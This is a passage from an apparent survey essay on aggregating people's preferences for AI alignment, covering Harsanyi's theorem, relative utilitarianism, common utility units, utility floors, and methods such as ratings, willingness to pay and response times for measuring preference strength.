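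The Nash product requires a zero for each person but no common unit. Tripling one person's utilities triples the product for every response, so the ranking stays the same. Choosing the zeros is difficult, and the choice can change which response wins. Suppose one response gives two users gains of 9 and 1 over their zeros, and another gives them 4 and 2. The first response wins by 9 to 8. If we put the first user's zero 10 units lower, the gains become 19 and 1 against 14 and 2, and the second response wins by 28 to 19. For a chatbot, the zero might be the utility of a refusal, of a blank reply or of the base model's usual answer, and nothing in the data determines which is right.

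### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

Alignment researchers usually try to maximize average utility. Aouad and colleagues justify adding utilities with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, as does *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. The theorem is about choices between lotteries, which suits language models because a policy is a lottery over responses.

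The theorem assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. If Ann is indifferent between getting C for certain and an even chance of A or B, then C's utility for her is halfway between theirs. It assumes that the collective preference has the same form, with its own utility $W$, and that the collective is indifferent between two policies whenever every individual is. It follows that

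$$W(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(\pi) + c$$

for some weights $w_i$ and constant $c$. The proof idea is short. Two policies that give everyone the same utilities must have the same value of $W$, so $W$ depends only on those utilities. Mixing two policies mixes people's utilities and $W$ in the same proportions, so the dependence must be linear.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Expected utility has no natural unit, so we could double all of Ann's utilities, halve her weight and get the same collective preference. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until we choose a unit for each person. In the example with three users, the theorem allows both weights of 1, 1 and 1, which favour A by 20 to 6, and weights of 1, 1 and 4, which favour B by 24 to 20. It also applies to only one set of preferences at a time, so it doesn't specify how the weights should change if someone's preferences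 change. Arrow's conditions address that kind of question.

In papers that maximise average utility, the unit of utility depends on the modelling assumptions. Aouad and colleagues assume that the random part of every user's choices has the same spread, which amounts to measuring everyone's utility in units of noise. Gölz and colleagues, in their work on distortion, measure utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat a utility of 0.3 as worth the same whoever has it. These assumptions may be reasonable, but they are not part of Harsanyi's theorem.

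### Giving everyone the same range

One way to choose the units is to give everyone the same range. Relative utilitarianism, for which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms in 1999, rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, then adds them up. In the example with three users, this gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1. Suppose we add a response C, which the first two users value at 40 and the third at 0.

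| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the first two users | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Utility for the third user | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Rescaled total without C | 2 | 1 | |
| Rescaled total with C | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

For the first two users, A now lies only a quarter of the way from worst to best, so B leads A by 1 to 0.5. The same reversal occurs if C was an option from the start and these two users raise their utility for it from 5 to 40. Nobody's utility for A or B has changed, so this violates IIA. C has the highest total, so the reversal matters only when the model can't give C, perhaps because a filter blocks it.

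Sen's result explains why relative utilitarianism violates IIA. Rescaled totals stay the same if we multiply one person's original utilities by ten, so they use only cardinal data without comparison between people. Relative utilitarianism produces a ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so IIA must fail.

Relative utilitarianism ignores extra copies of a response, which can change a Borda ranking, because the copies leave everyone's best and worst responses unchanged. However, it is sensitive to a single extreme response. This matters in RLHF, where an annotator sees only a few of the possible responses. If one annotator has rated only two nearly identical responses, rescaling turns the small gap between them into a full unit, as large as another annotator's gap between a correct answer and a dangerous one.

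A developer can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) does so for the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. The researchers asked 26 people to choose between pairs of outcomes for the whole system, each described by six measures, such as the years of life gained per donor and the distance that hearts travel. About 40 answers per person were enough to estimate how much weight that person gave each measure. These answers determine only the ratios between a person's weights, so the researchers scaled each person's six weights to add up to 1 and then averaged them across people.

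Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so with this scaling everybody's worst and best possible combined scores on the six measures are exactly 1 apart. That range depends on where the researchers set the ends of each measure, not on which allocation policies are available, so adding a policy can't reverse the order of two others.

Each person's influence also depends on the formula used to scale the weights. The paper describes a second formula, which makes the squares of the weights add up to 1, and treats it as equivalent to the first. The two are equivalent for describing one person's preferences but not for averaging several people's. Someone who cares about a single measure has a weight of 1 on it under either formula. Someone who cares equally about all six has weights of 0.17 under the formula the paper used for averaging and 0.41 under the other. Averaging with the other formula would therefore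 have given people with broad concerns up to 2.4 times as much influence relative to people with a single concern.

The choice of formula probably made little difference to the main conclusion here. In simulations, a policy trained to maximise the averaged utility did better than the current US policy on five of the six measures. It did worse only on average distance travelled, which rose from 610 to 731 miles and had an average weight of just 0.04. When a change improves nearly everything people care about, most ways of comparing the strength of their preferences lead to the same conclusion. The formula would matter more for a chatbot whose users want opposite things.

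### Whether such comparisons mean anything

Some economists have doubted that comparisons of preference strength between people have a factual answer. In 1938, Lionel Robbins recalled a story about an official in India explaining utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin, who replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as a member of the lowest caste. Robbins disagreed, but could think of no observation that would settle the matter. He concluded that we can assume people have equal capacities for satisfaction, but on ethical rather than scientific grounds. Arrow went further and rejected interpersonal comparisons altogether.

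Robbins seems right that choice data alone can't refute the Brahmin, but a developer still has to compare people, because one policy has to serve everyone and will favour some people's preferences over others'. Ordinary RLHF does this implicitly. Aouad and colleagues showed that it gives less weight to people with firm preferences, and nobody has offered an ethical argument for that. If weights are an ethical choice, it is better to make the choice openly.

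Precise comparisons are also often unnecessary. Sen suggested considering a range of plausible exchange rates between people's units and accepting a conclusion if it holds for all of them. In the original example with three users, A beats B unless one of the third user's units is worth more than three and a third of anyone else's. In the college chatbot example, where mentioning the Pell Grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the rest better off by 10 each, mentioning it is better unless we value a unit for the second group at less than 0.4 of a unit for the first.

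How plausible a comparison is also depends on what we are comparing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are hardest to justify if utility is a feeling that only the person who has it can observe. If utility means getting what you want, we could treat everyone as equally well off when they get their favourite option, as relative utilitarianism does. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected in 1995 that this may be unfair to people with modest tastes. It treats someone who is happy with cheap food as no better off than someone who has caviar and would be satisfied with nothing less. Comparisons are easier to defend when an outsider can check what is being compared, such as whether a student found out how to pay for college. But many disagreements about responses concern tone or length, which offer nothing comparable to check.

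### A common unit

Part of Arrow's complaint was that utilitarians never said where their numbers came from. He told an interviewer in 1987, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote this remark and respond by proposing that people's utilities are comparable if we can measure them all with one kind of change.

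Imagine people who care about various things but who all value an extra dollar equally, whatever else they have. If we measure each person's utility in dollars, a gap of 5 means the same for everyone. Caradonna and Raines extend this idea to changes that don't involve money or any other physical good. Let $\varphi_t$ be a change that turns any outcome $x$ into another outcome, with $t$ setting its size. Making a change of size 2 and then one of size 3 must have the same effect as one change of size 5. The change is a common unit if it raises everyone's utility by exactly its size:

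$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ and every outcome } x \text{ where the change is possible}$$

We can define the change without referring to anyone's preferences, just as we can define a metre without referring to the objects we measure. But whether the change works as a unit depends on people's preferences. If, starting from some outcome, there is no change that everyone would welcome, no common unit exists.

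Their main aggregation theorem concerns a planner who uses only utility gaps in a common unit. If the planner also satisfies IIA, treats everyone alike and always favours outcomes that benefit somebody and harm nobody, the planner must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers had proved this for planners who assume that gaps are comparable. The new version covers only people who share a unit, and it includes a justification for comparing their gaps.

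#### Different units, different answers

A population can have more than one common unit, and the choice between them can change the result. In the earlier example of the pet owner who asks about physical discipline, the model might give one of three responses: a rejection of physical discipline, a list of methods, or gibberish. Ann's utilities for the three are 10, 5 and 0, and Bob's are 4, 10 and 0. Each person's utilities are on a separate scale, so Ann's 10 can't yet be compared with Bob's. They disagree about whether the rejection or the list is better, but both want the model to produce less gibberish, and this shared preference can supply a common unit.

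| Common unit | Ann's gain from rejection over list | Bob's gain from list over rejection | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving probability from gibberish to the rejection | 0.5 | 1.5 | Always the list |
| Moving probability from gibberish to the list | 1 | 0.6 | Always the rejection |

Bob values the rejection only slightly more than gibberish. If we use that small difference as the unit, his preference for the list is many units large. The other unit makes Ann's preference large in the same way. Neither choice of unit is a mistake, and in both cases the planner adds up utilities as the theorem requires.

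A third unit leads to the Nash product. We raise the probabilities of the rejection and the list by the same percentage, rather than by a fixed amount, taking the added probability from gibberish. Since gibberish is worth 0 to both people, this raises both of their expected utilities by that percentage, and so raises the logarithms of those utilities by equal amounts. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximizing the product of the utilities. If the model gives the rejection with probability $q$ and the list otherwise, the product is $(5+5q)(10-6q)$, which is largest at $q = \tfrac13$, so the planner now chooses a mixture of the two.

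Caradonna and Raines find the same pattern for people who rank lotteries over sums of money by expected utility. Using a shift of probability between prizes as the unit gives Harsanyi's weighted sums, with weights that depend on the prizes chosen. A shift from the worst prize to the best gives relative utilitarianism. Using a proportional increase in the probability of every prize except the worst gives the Nash product. They prove that in a sufficiently varied population, only these units and blends of them are possible.

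That result also bears on an old criticism of Harsanyi, that a person's expected utilities describe how they choose between gambles and need not measure how well off they are. The critics see no reason to add those numbers rather than their squares or another version that ranks the same outcomes in the same order. Caradonna and Raines can answer that in such a population, suitably scaled expected utilities, their logarithms and the blends are the only versions that share a unit. Their test shows when it is consistent to treat utilities as having a common unit. They don't claim that the numbers measure what anyone feels, so the test would not have settled Robbins's disagreement with the Brahmin.

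Under this theory, a developer can compare the strength of people's preferences only if those people agree about something. If the only possible responses were the rejection and the list, every shift in probability that pleased Ann would displease Bob, and they would have no common unit. When several units exist, someone has to choose one. Publishing that choice would let users see whose preferences it magnifies, which they can't see from an unexplained set of weights.

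### Protections that need no common scale

Some guarantees avoid the problem because they compare each person only with themselves. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies floors on individual utility. As before, a person's utility from a model is their average gain over tossing a coin on every query. The developer maximises a weighted sum of these utilities, but no one's utility may fall below a floor $b_i$:

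$$\max \sum_i w_i U_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i$$

With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than they would with a coin toss. A lower floor lets each person lose at most some share, such as 5%, of the most they could gain if the model served them alone. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten doesn't change when she is above either floor, so the developer doesn't need to know how her units compare with Bob's.

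Other floors do need a common scale. The paper also considers setting everyone's floor at the highest level that the worst-off person can reach, which requires comparing levels between people. Another proposal allows some people to lose if others gain enough, which requires comparing the sizes of gains and losses between people. Whichever floor a developer uses, they still have to choose weights for the sum being maximised, though the floor limits the damage from choosing them badly.

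Floors affect how much each person counts. The paper proves that the best model with floors is also a best model without floors when the weights are $w_i + \eta_i$. The extra weight $\eta_i$ is never negative, and it is positive only for people whom the floor holds exactly at their minimum. Floors therefore partly determine the weights, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves unspecified, by adding weight for people who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

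How much protection floors can give depends on how people's preferences conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob want opposite responses to a single query. Any policy better than a coin toss for one of them is worse for the other, so floors of zero force the model to toss a coin. With two equally common queries, the model can do better. Suppose they disagree on both, but Ann cares ten times as much about the first as the second, and Bob cares ten times as much about the second as the first. Following Ann on the first and Bob on the second leaves both well above zero. In a large population, though, preferences may vary so much that only a coin toss meets everyone's floor of zero. Allowing small losses gives the developer more policies to choose from.

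The researchers tested floors on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between language model responses by people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons and estimated each person's weights on 15 features of the responses. When annotators chose almost deterministically, maximising average utility, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship each left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen minimum, but average utility dropped as the floor rose towards zero.

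Most of that loss came from a small number of annotators whose floors were binding. Removing any of them from the population would have let the model serve everyone else better, but excluding them from the data would defeat the purpose of the floors, which exist to protect them. A floor also protects people regardless of what they want. For instance, if an annotator's utility depends on other users receiving dangerous instructions, withholding those instructions counts as a harm to that annotator. A developer therefore has to decide which preferences deserve protection before setting floors.

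In the main experiments, each floor was a fraction of the best total utility and was the same for everyone, so these experiments relied on a common scale. A separate test used personal floors, which let each annotator lose at most 5% of their own best-case utility. The pattern was similar, with a few people accounting for almost all of the effects that annotators had on one another.

These guarantees hold for estimated preferences, which can be wrong. The fitted weights predicted 74.5% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing, so an annotator who appears to be above the floor may be below it. Estimates of who makes whom worse off are even less reliable. When the researchers estimated these effects separately from two random halves of each annotator's comparisons, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39.

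## Measuring strength of preference in practice

Adding up people's utilities is the best-known way around Arrow's theorem, but it requires developers to measure how strongly each person prefers one response to another. People can rate responses, use labels such as "slightly better", name sums of money or choose between gambles. Developers can also record how long people take to decide. The resulting numbers are useful for a single person only if a gap of 2 is worth as much to that person as two gaps of 1. Adding them across people also requires a gap of 2 to mean the same for Ann as for Bob. Most of the evidence is about comparisons within one person's numbers.

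### Ratings

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains 68,371 ratings of responses from 21 language models, made by 1,500 people from 75 countries who talked with the models. Participants rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, including a survey, so each rating cost about 23 pence.

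The researchers chose a slider partly because we can turn ratings into a ranking but not the reverse. They acknowledge that rating is more demanding than ranking, and so noisier, and that ratings are less comparable between people. For example, suppose two people who keep to the middle of the slider give response A 60 and B 50, while a third, who uses its whole length, gives A 10 and B 90. B has the higher average, 63 to 43. The third person may care eight times as much as each of the others, or may just move the slider further.

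PRISM measured welfare by a model's average rating and by how often people rated it above the others they saw. The second measure doesn't depend on how people use the slider, but it leaves out how strongly they prefer one model to another.

In 2025, 530 of these people returned for a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which they talked with four models, then rated and ranked all four. The highest-rated model was also the highest-ranked in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. That is modest consistency for two questions about the same conversations in one sitting, and the gaps between an individual's ratings are probably less reliable than their order. Simulation is cheaper but much less accurate. When GPT-4o simulated each participant and read the same conversations, it picked that person's favourite in only 40% of trials.

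Whole-group averages look better. Participants also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10. The table gives each model's average difference from a generic model.

| Model | Rating (0–100) | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, adapted to each user | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's preferences | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic, with a prompt describing the user | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

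Two measures of the same gaps should give the same ratios. The first gain is 1.3 times the second on both measures, and the loss is 62% of the largest gain when measured in ratings and 51% when measured in dollars. The similarity is encouraging, but people who had just rated the models may have based their payments on those ratings.

Ratings also measure what people like at the time, and even a perfect measure of how strongly they like a response would not show whether it is good for them. With length held fixed, each extra point on a ten-point scale of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) raised a conversation's rating by 2.3 points.

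### Graded labels

Many datasets already contain rough labels of preference strength. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, annotators compare two responses on a scale from −3 to 3. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tested these labels by setting aside one annotator's judgment wherever all the others preferred the same response. The stronger the others' preferences, the more often that annotator agreed with them.

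The labels therefore contain information, but it may not be about how much is at stake, since annotators would also agree about an obvious spelling error that matters little. The paper also points out that the test does not show that the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose two annotators find A slightly better (1 point each) and a third finds B better (2 points). A and B tie, but if "better" stands for a gap five times as large as "slightly better", B should win by 5 to 2.

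*ResponseRank* (2025) uses strength labels only to rank comparisons from weaker to stronger, so it doesn't assume equal steps between labels. On MultiPref, where annotators mark each preference as slight or clear, this raised a reward model's score on the RewardBench benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement between annotators to measure strength worked better, matching standard training with about 30% fewer comparisons. But agreement is a poor substitute for intensity when people want different things. If 20% of users need to hear about the Pell Grant and 80% would mildly prefer not to, agreement shows which side most users are on, but not that the minority's preference is stronger.

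The usual way of combining graded judgments can also hide intensity. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), three to five annotators rated each response in HelpSteer2, and the ratings were averaged after outliers were removed. This is sensible if the annotators are all estimating one quality, but if their preferences differ, it may discard the rating of the one person who cares a great deal.

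### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum proved that ordinal labels cannot settle trade-offs between prompts, and they collected data that might settle them. Their CardinalPrefs dataset has over 25,000 judgments of response pairs drawn from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, chose the better response in each pair and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. In a variant, the annotators valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum reported that giving a value made each label take 6 to 10% longer.

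Money has an advantage over stars or labels, because $5 is five times $1, while a five-star answer is not five times as good as a one-star answer. Training then fits the reward gap to the stated amount $w$ by minimising the average of

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2$$

where $w$ is the value of moving from $y$ to $y'$. For a single pair, the best-fitting gap is the average of the stated amounts. In an earlier example, a quarter of people preferred A by 6 units and the rest preferred B by 0.69, and Bradley–Terry training gave A and B equal rewards. If these people stated their preferences accurately, the new loss would put A ahead by 0.98, the true difference in average utility.

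This method could also satisfy IIA. If people state their true utility gaps and a representative group judges every pair, the average gap between A and C equals the average gap between A and B plus the average gap between B and C. The method then doesn't have to compromise between pairs, so adding a third response does not change the gap between the first two.

#### The experiments

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on choices alone, using Direct Preference Optimization. They then compared how well each model's implied rewards predicted amounts held back from training. The first model's mean squared error was 56% lower. They conclude that the amounts contain information that Bradley–Terry training does not recover.

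Some of the improvement may come from learning how large the amounts typically are. A model trained on amounts learns this, while a model trained on choices is fitted to match win rates, so the first could have a lower error even if the sizes of the amounts were random. Whitfill and Slocum reduced this problem by giving the amounts the same overall spread as Bradley–Terry rewards. A stronger check would be to train a third model on the same choices with the amounts shuffled between pairs.

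The paper also argues against Bradley–Terry on the grounds that the distribution of amounts is more peaked than a logistic curve. This argument seems mistaken, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in judging any one pair but doesn't restrict how gaps vary from pair to pair.

The most direct experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which whole model they preferred. The annotators also compared the responses to each prompt and stated amounts. A training procedure then chose how much weight to put on each model, using either the amounts or the choices alone. It favoured the model that the annotator preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases when it used amounts, and in 83.3% when it used choices. The two versions disagreed in 48 cases, where the amounts led to a correct answer 92% of the time and the choices 33%. (These add up to more than 100%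 because either answer counted as correct if the annotator was indifferent.)

This is good evidence that stated amounts capture how one person trades off one prompt against another. It is weaker than it looks because annotators who had just priced three improvements might have added up their own figures to choose a model, and because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

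A second experiment used a reward model in place of people. Training on the exact gaps between its scores produced a model with a 50% higher average reward than training only on which option scored higher. This shows how valuable perfect measurements would be, but the experiment didn't test how well people can provide them.

The last experiment trained a small language model on the human data. The first four rows below give the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favoured the annotator's choice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the pairs by whether they concerned substance or style. The Arena-Hard benchmark measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's.

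| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

This pattern fits the theory. The model trained on amounts did not get noticeably more pairs right overall, but it did better on the pairs that annotators valued most and worse on style. A developer who cares more about accuracy than polish would accept that trade-off. Still, both methods were close to guessing over all pairs, and both models lost more than 90% of their comparisons with GPT-4. The results also depended heavily on the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, training on amounts got 65% of all pairs right, compared with 50% for the other method. With a stronger penalty, both methods fell to 34%.

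#### One developer or many people

These experiments do not show that a developer can compare one person's strength of preference with another's. Whitfill and Slocum say they are not solving a social choice problem. They model a single developer's preferences, and the five annotators in effect stand in for that developer.

The paper divides each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. If all five annotators are estimating the same developer's preferences, this makes sense because it corrects for their using different scales to measure the same thing. The paper justifies the step with a theorem that multiplying a utility function by a constant does not change the preferences it represents. That is true of one person's utilities, but rescaling several people's utilities before adding them changes how much each person counts.

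Dividing by the standard deviation assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. After this step, an annotator who cared ten times as much as the others about everything would look the same as they do. The researchers find the smooth, single-peaked distribution of the rescaled amounts reassuring, but it would have that shape whether or not everyone's preferences were equally strong.

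The rescaling can also bring back violations of IIA. Suppose Ann prefers A to B by 2, Bob prefers B to A by 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1, so A wins. If Ann also judges some pairs with far more at stake, her standard deviation might rise to 4, which shrinks her 2 to 0.5, and B wins. In CardinalPrefs no two annotators judged the same training pair, so we cannot tell from the data whether an annotator gave larger amounts because of the pairs they saw or because they tend to give larger amounts in general. A small separate test found that annotators agreed about 67% of the time. Annotators also received bonuses for agreement, which encourages care but can reward guessing what others will say.

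Leaving the amounts in dollars creates a different problem because it gives more weight to richer users. Suppose that a better answer would benefit two users equally, and that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone. A user with ten times the income would then pay ten times as much for the answer. Caradonna and Raines note that economists have found little justification for treating utilities measured in money as comparable between people, and that Paul Samuelson called adding them up a "perversion". Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of income, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care.

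Nobody paid anything in either study. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure makes honesty the best strategy. A person states the most they would pay, a computer draws a random price, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than their bid. The bid determines whether they buy but not what they pay, so misstating it can only hurt them. PRISM-X used this procedure with imaginary money, while Whitfill and Slocum simply asked. They cite research that found little difference between real and hypothetical payments. Exaggeration does no harm if everyone exaggerates by the same factor, because that stretches every gap equally, but it could distort the results if some people exaggerate more than others or if everyone exaggerates on topics where caring a lot sounds admirable.

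### Choices between lotteries

Economists can also measure strength of preference without money. Suppose that someone prefers A to B and B to C. We ask whether they would rather have B for certain or a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, and adjust $p$ until they are indifferent. If they rank gambles by expected utility, then

$$u(B) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(C)$$

Setting $u(A)=1$ and $u(C)=0$ makes $u(B)$ equal to $p$. If each question halves the range of possible values, five questions narrow $p$ to a range of about 0.03.

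Gambles can also measure trade-offs between prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, one developer values a better medical answer at 100 and a better poem at 0.2, while another values them at 0.1 and 0.2. Ordinary labels cannot distinguish these developers. We could distinguish them with a single gamble by offering each a choice between a model that always gives the better poem and one that gives the better medical answer with probability $p$. The first developer would choose the medical model whenever $p$ is above 0.002, and the second would choose the poetry model even if $p$ were 1.

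The first developer's answer also shows a weakness of the method, since few people can judge whether a chance of 0.002 is worth taking. Each number requires several questions about at least three responses. People who dislike risk will also demand a higher $p$ for reasons unrelated to the responses. Comparing numbers between people requires two reference responses whose difference is worth the same to everyone, which the gambles cannot establish. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lotteries as future work, and there seems to be no published test of them on language model responses.

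Zilberstein and colleagues used a related method in their work on heart transplants, asking people to compare bundles of outcomes instead of gambles. They chose each question based on the person's earlier answers. They also let people explain their answers in writing, but language models that read these explanations predicted choices no better than a simple weighted sum. Comparing bundles might be a more practical way to measure trade-offs between qualities of a response, though not to measure how much one person cares compared with another.

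### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they prefer one option strongly. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate average utility from anonymous annotators who each make one comparison. They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that starts at zero and drifts towards the preferred option at a speed $v$, the utility gap. The person chooses when the total reaches $b$ or $-b$. For a positive gap, this gives

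$$P(\text{preferred option}) = \sigma(2bv), \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

where $\tanh$ is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, so the theory keeps the usual assumption about choices and adds one about time. The table uses $b = 0.5$.

| Utility gap | Picks preferred option | Average time, relative to an indifferent person |
|---|---|---|
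| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |
| 60 | almost 100% | 3% |

Choices barely distinguish a utility gap of 6 from one of 60, but decision times differ by a factor of ten. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that turns each decision time into a number, positive if the person chose A and negative if they chose B. For each person, these numbers average out to the utility gap between A and B, so across a group they average out to the group's average gap. With enough data, the method finds the response with the highest average utility, which no method that uses only anonymous choices can guarantee.

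Echenique and colleagues present this kind of measurement as an answer to Arrow's theorem, but comparing people this way requires assuming that they all have the same threshold $b$, which represents caution. If Ann's threshold is twice Bob's and both have a gap of 6, she takes twice as long, and a developer who assumed that both had Bob's threshold would conclude from her average time that she cares less than half as much. The method would therefore give careful people less influence than hasty ones. The researchers acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time.

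They tested the method on simulated data and on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and $10 later. They compared their estimate with an average of weights fitted separately to each person's choices. The angle between the two was about 3.6°, versus 6.5° for an estimate from pooled choices alone. That is an improvement, but the estimate from pooled choices was already accurate, and choosing between two sums of money takes far less reading than choosing between two essays.

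The evidence is less encouraging for language models. *ResponseRank* found that response time was not a useful sign of strength in MultiPref, perhaps because the recorded time included labeling strength and explaining choices. Reading also adds to response time, since two long answers take minutes to read even if one is far better. Echenique and colleagues discuss a correction for time spent taking in the options, but reading time depends on both the text and the reader.

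Two other papers give theoretical support for using response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a training loss in which small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model shown only a new person's choices cannot always learn that person's reward, but that it can if it is also shown response times. Both papers assume drift-diffusion. Recording response times takes almost no effort, so developers could start before anyone knows how to use them well.

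### The methods compared

| Method | What people do | What it measures for one person | What comparing people assumes | Cost | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Place each response on a slider | Gaps, if they use the slider evenly | Everyone uses the slider alike | About 23 pence per rating in PRISM | Ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time |
| Graded labels | Choose "slightly better", "much better" and so on | Order of strengths, but not their spacing | The same words stand for the same gaps | Very little, and many datasets have them | Strong labels predict agreement, with little gain in training |
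| Willingness to pay | State the most they would pay for the better response | Gaps in money | A dollar is worth the same to everyone, or everyone's preferences are equally strong overall | 6–10% more time | Predicted which model a person preferred in 90% of cases, against 83% for choices |
| Lotteries | Choose between a certain response and a gamble | Gaps, if they follow expected utility | Two reference responses are equally far apart for everyone | Several questions for each number | Apparently untested on model responses |
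| Response times | Nothing extra | Gaps, if drift-diffusion is accurate | Everyone is equally cautious | Almost nothing | Helped with choices about money, but not on MultiPref |

Every method needs an assumption to compare strength of preference between people, and none of the experiments tests these assumptions. Assumptions about how people use a scale are among the easier ones to improve.

### Differences in how people use scales

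Happiness researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because their surveys routinely ask people to rate their lives out of ten. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists standing doubts about such scales, including whether "6 out of 10" means the same for two people, or for one person a year later. Some of these differences are systematic. Barrington Leigh (2024) found that education predicts which people use only a few of a scale's points, as does income to a lesser extent. The resulting distortion is large enough to help explain why earlier studies that adjusted for income found that education seemed to add little to life satisfaction or even reduce it.

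A developer who averages ratings could make the same kind of mistake. If less educated users tend to choose 0, 5 or 10 while others use every point, the two groups will seem to differ in how strongly they feel. Cultural differences may matter too, since PRISM combines ratings from 75 countries.

One remedy is to have everyone rate the same fixed examples, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. Suppose Ann rates two reference responses at 20 and 60, while Bob rates them at 50 and 90. Ann then rates a new response at 50, and Bob rates it at 70. Ann's rating is three quarters of the way from her lower reference rating to her higher one, while Bob's is halfway between his. By this measure, Ann likes the new response more than Bob does, although she gave it a lower number.

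This works if Ann and Bob see the reference responses in the same way. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) makes that more plausible by using calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. A developer could do something similar for factual accuracy by asking annotators to rate an answer with one known error and another with five. If two annotators rated the same answer differently, the difference would mostly reflect how they use the scale.

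Preferences are harder to compare because there may be no pair of responses whose difference matters equally to everyone. If Ann cares twice as much as Bob about everything, including the difference between the reference responses, rescaling hides the fact that she cares more. Anchors can correct for differences in how people use numbers, but the developer still has to assume how much each person cares relative to the others. Using several pairs of reference responses on different topics would at least show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of pair.

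### Whether people give the same answer later

A measured preference is of little use if people would answer differently next week. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six cases appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another. People nearly always repeated their earlier choice on cases where almost everyone agreed, but changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time on controversial cases. Only 5 of the 52 people were consistent on every repeated case, and some chose each patient equally often.

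The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and applied these models to millions of possible cases. Models fitted to the same person's answers on different days agreed on 80% of the cases, compared with 89% for a simulated person who always followed one rule. Sampling error therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and people seem to change how they weigh the patients' characteristics from day to day.

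Some of this instability seems to come from close calls. In the controversial cases, people tended to be less consistent when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, though the correlation was moderate (0.43). In one of these cases, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. This fits the drift-diffusion account, but times varied so much that one could infer little from a single response time.

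This kind of instability is a reason to measure strength of preference. Someone who is nearly indifferent might prefer A to B by 0.1 one day and B to A by 0.1 the next, which hardly changes an average of stated amounts. If labels record only the choice, that person's label counts as much as one from someone with a strong preference. Measuring strength helps here only if people recognise that a decision is close and state a small amount.

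General principles may last longer than judgments about particular cases. When PRISM participants reread what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% chose to edit it. Agreeing with your own words is easier than making the same judgment again from scratch, so the 92% figure is not directly comparable to how often people repeat their judgments about particular cases.

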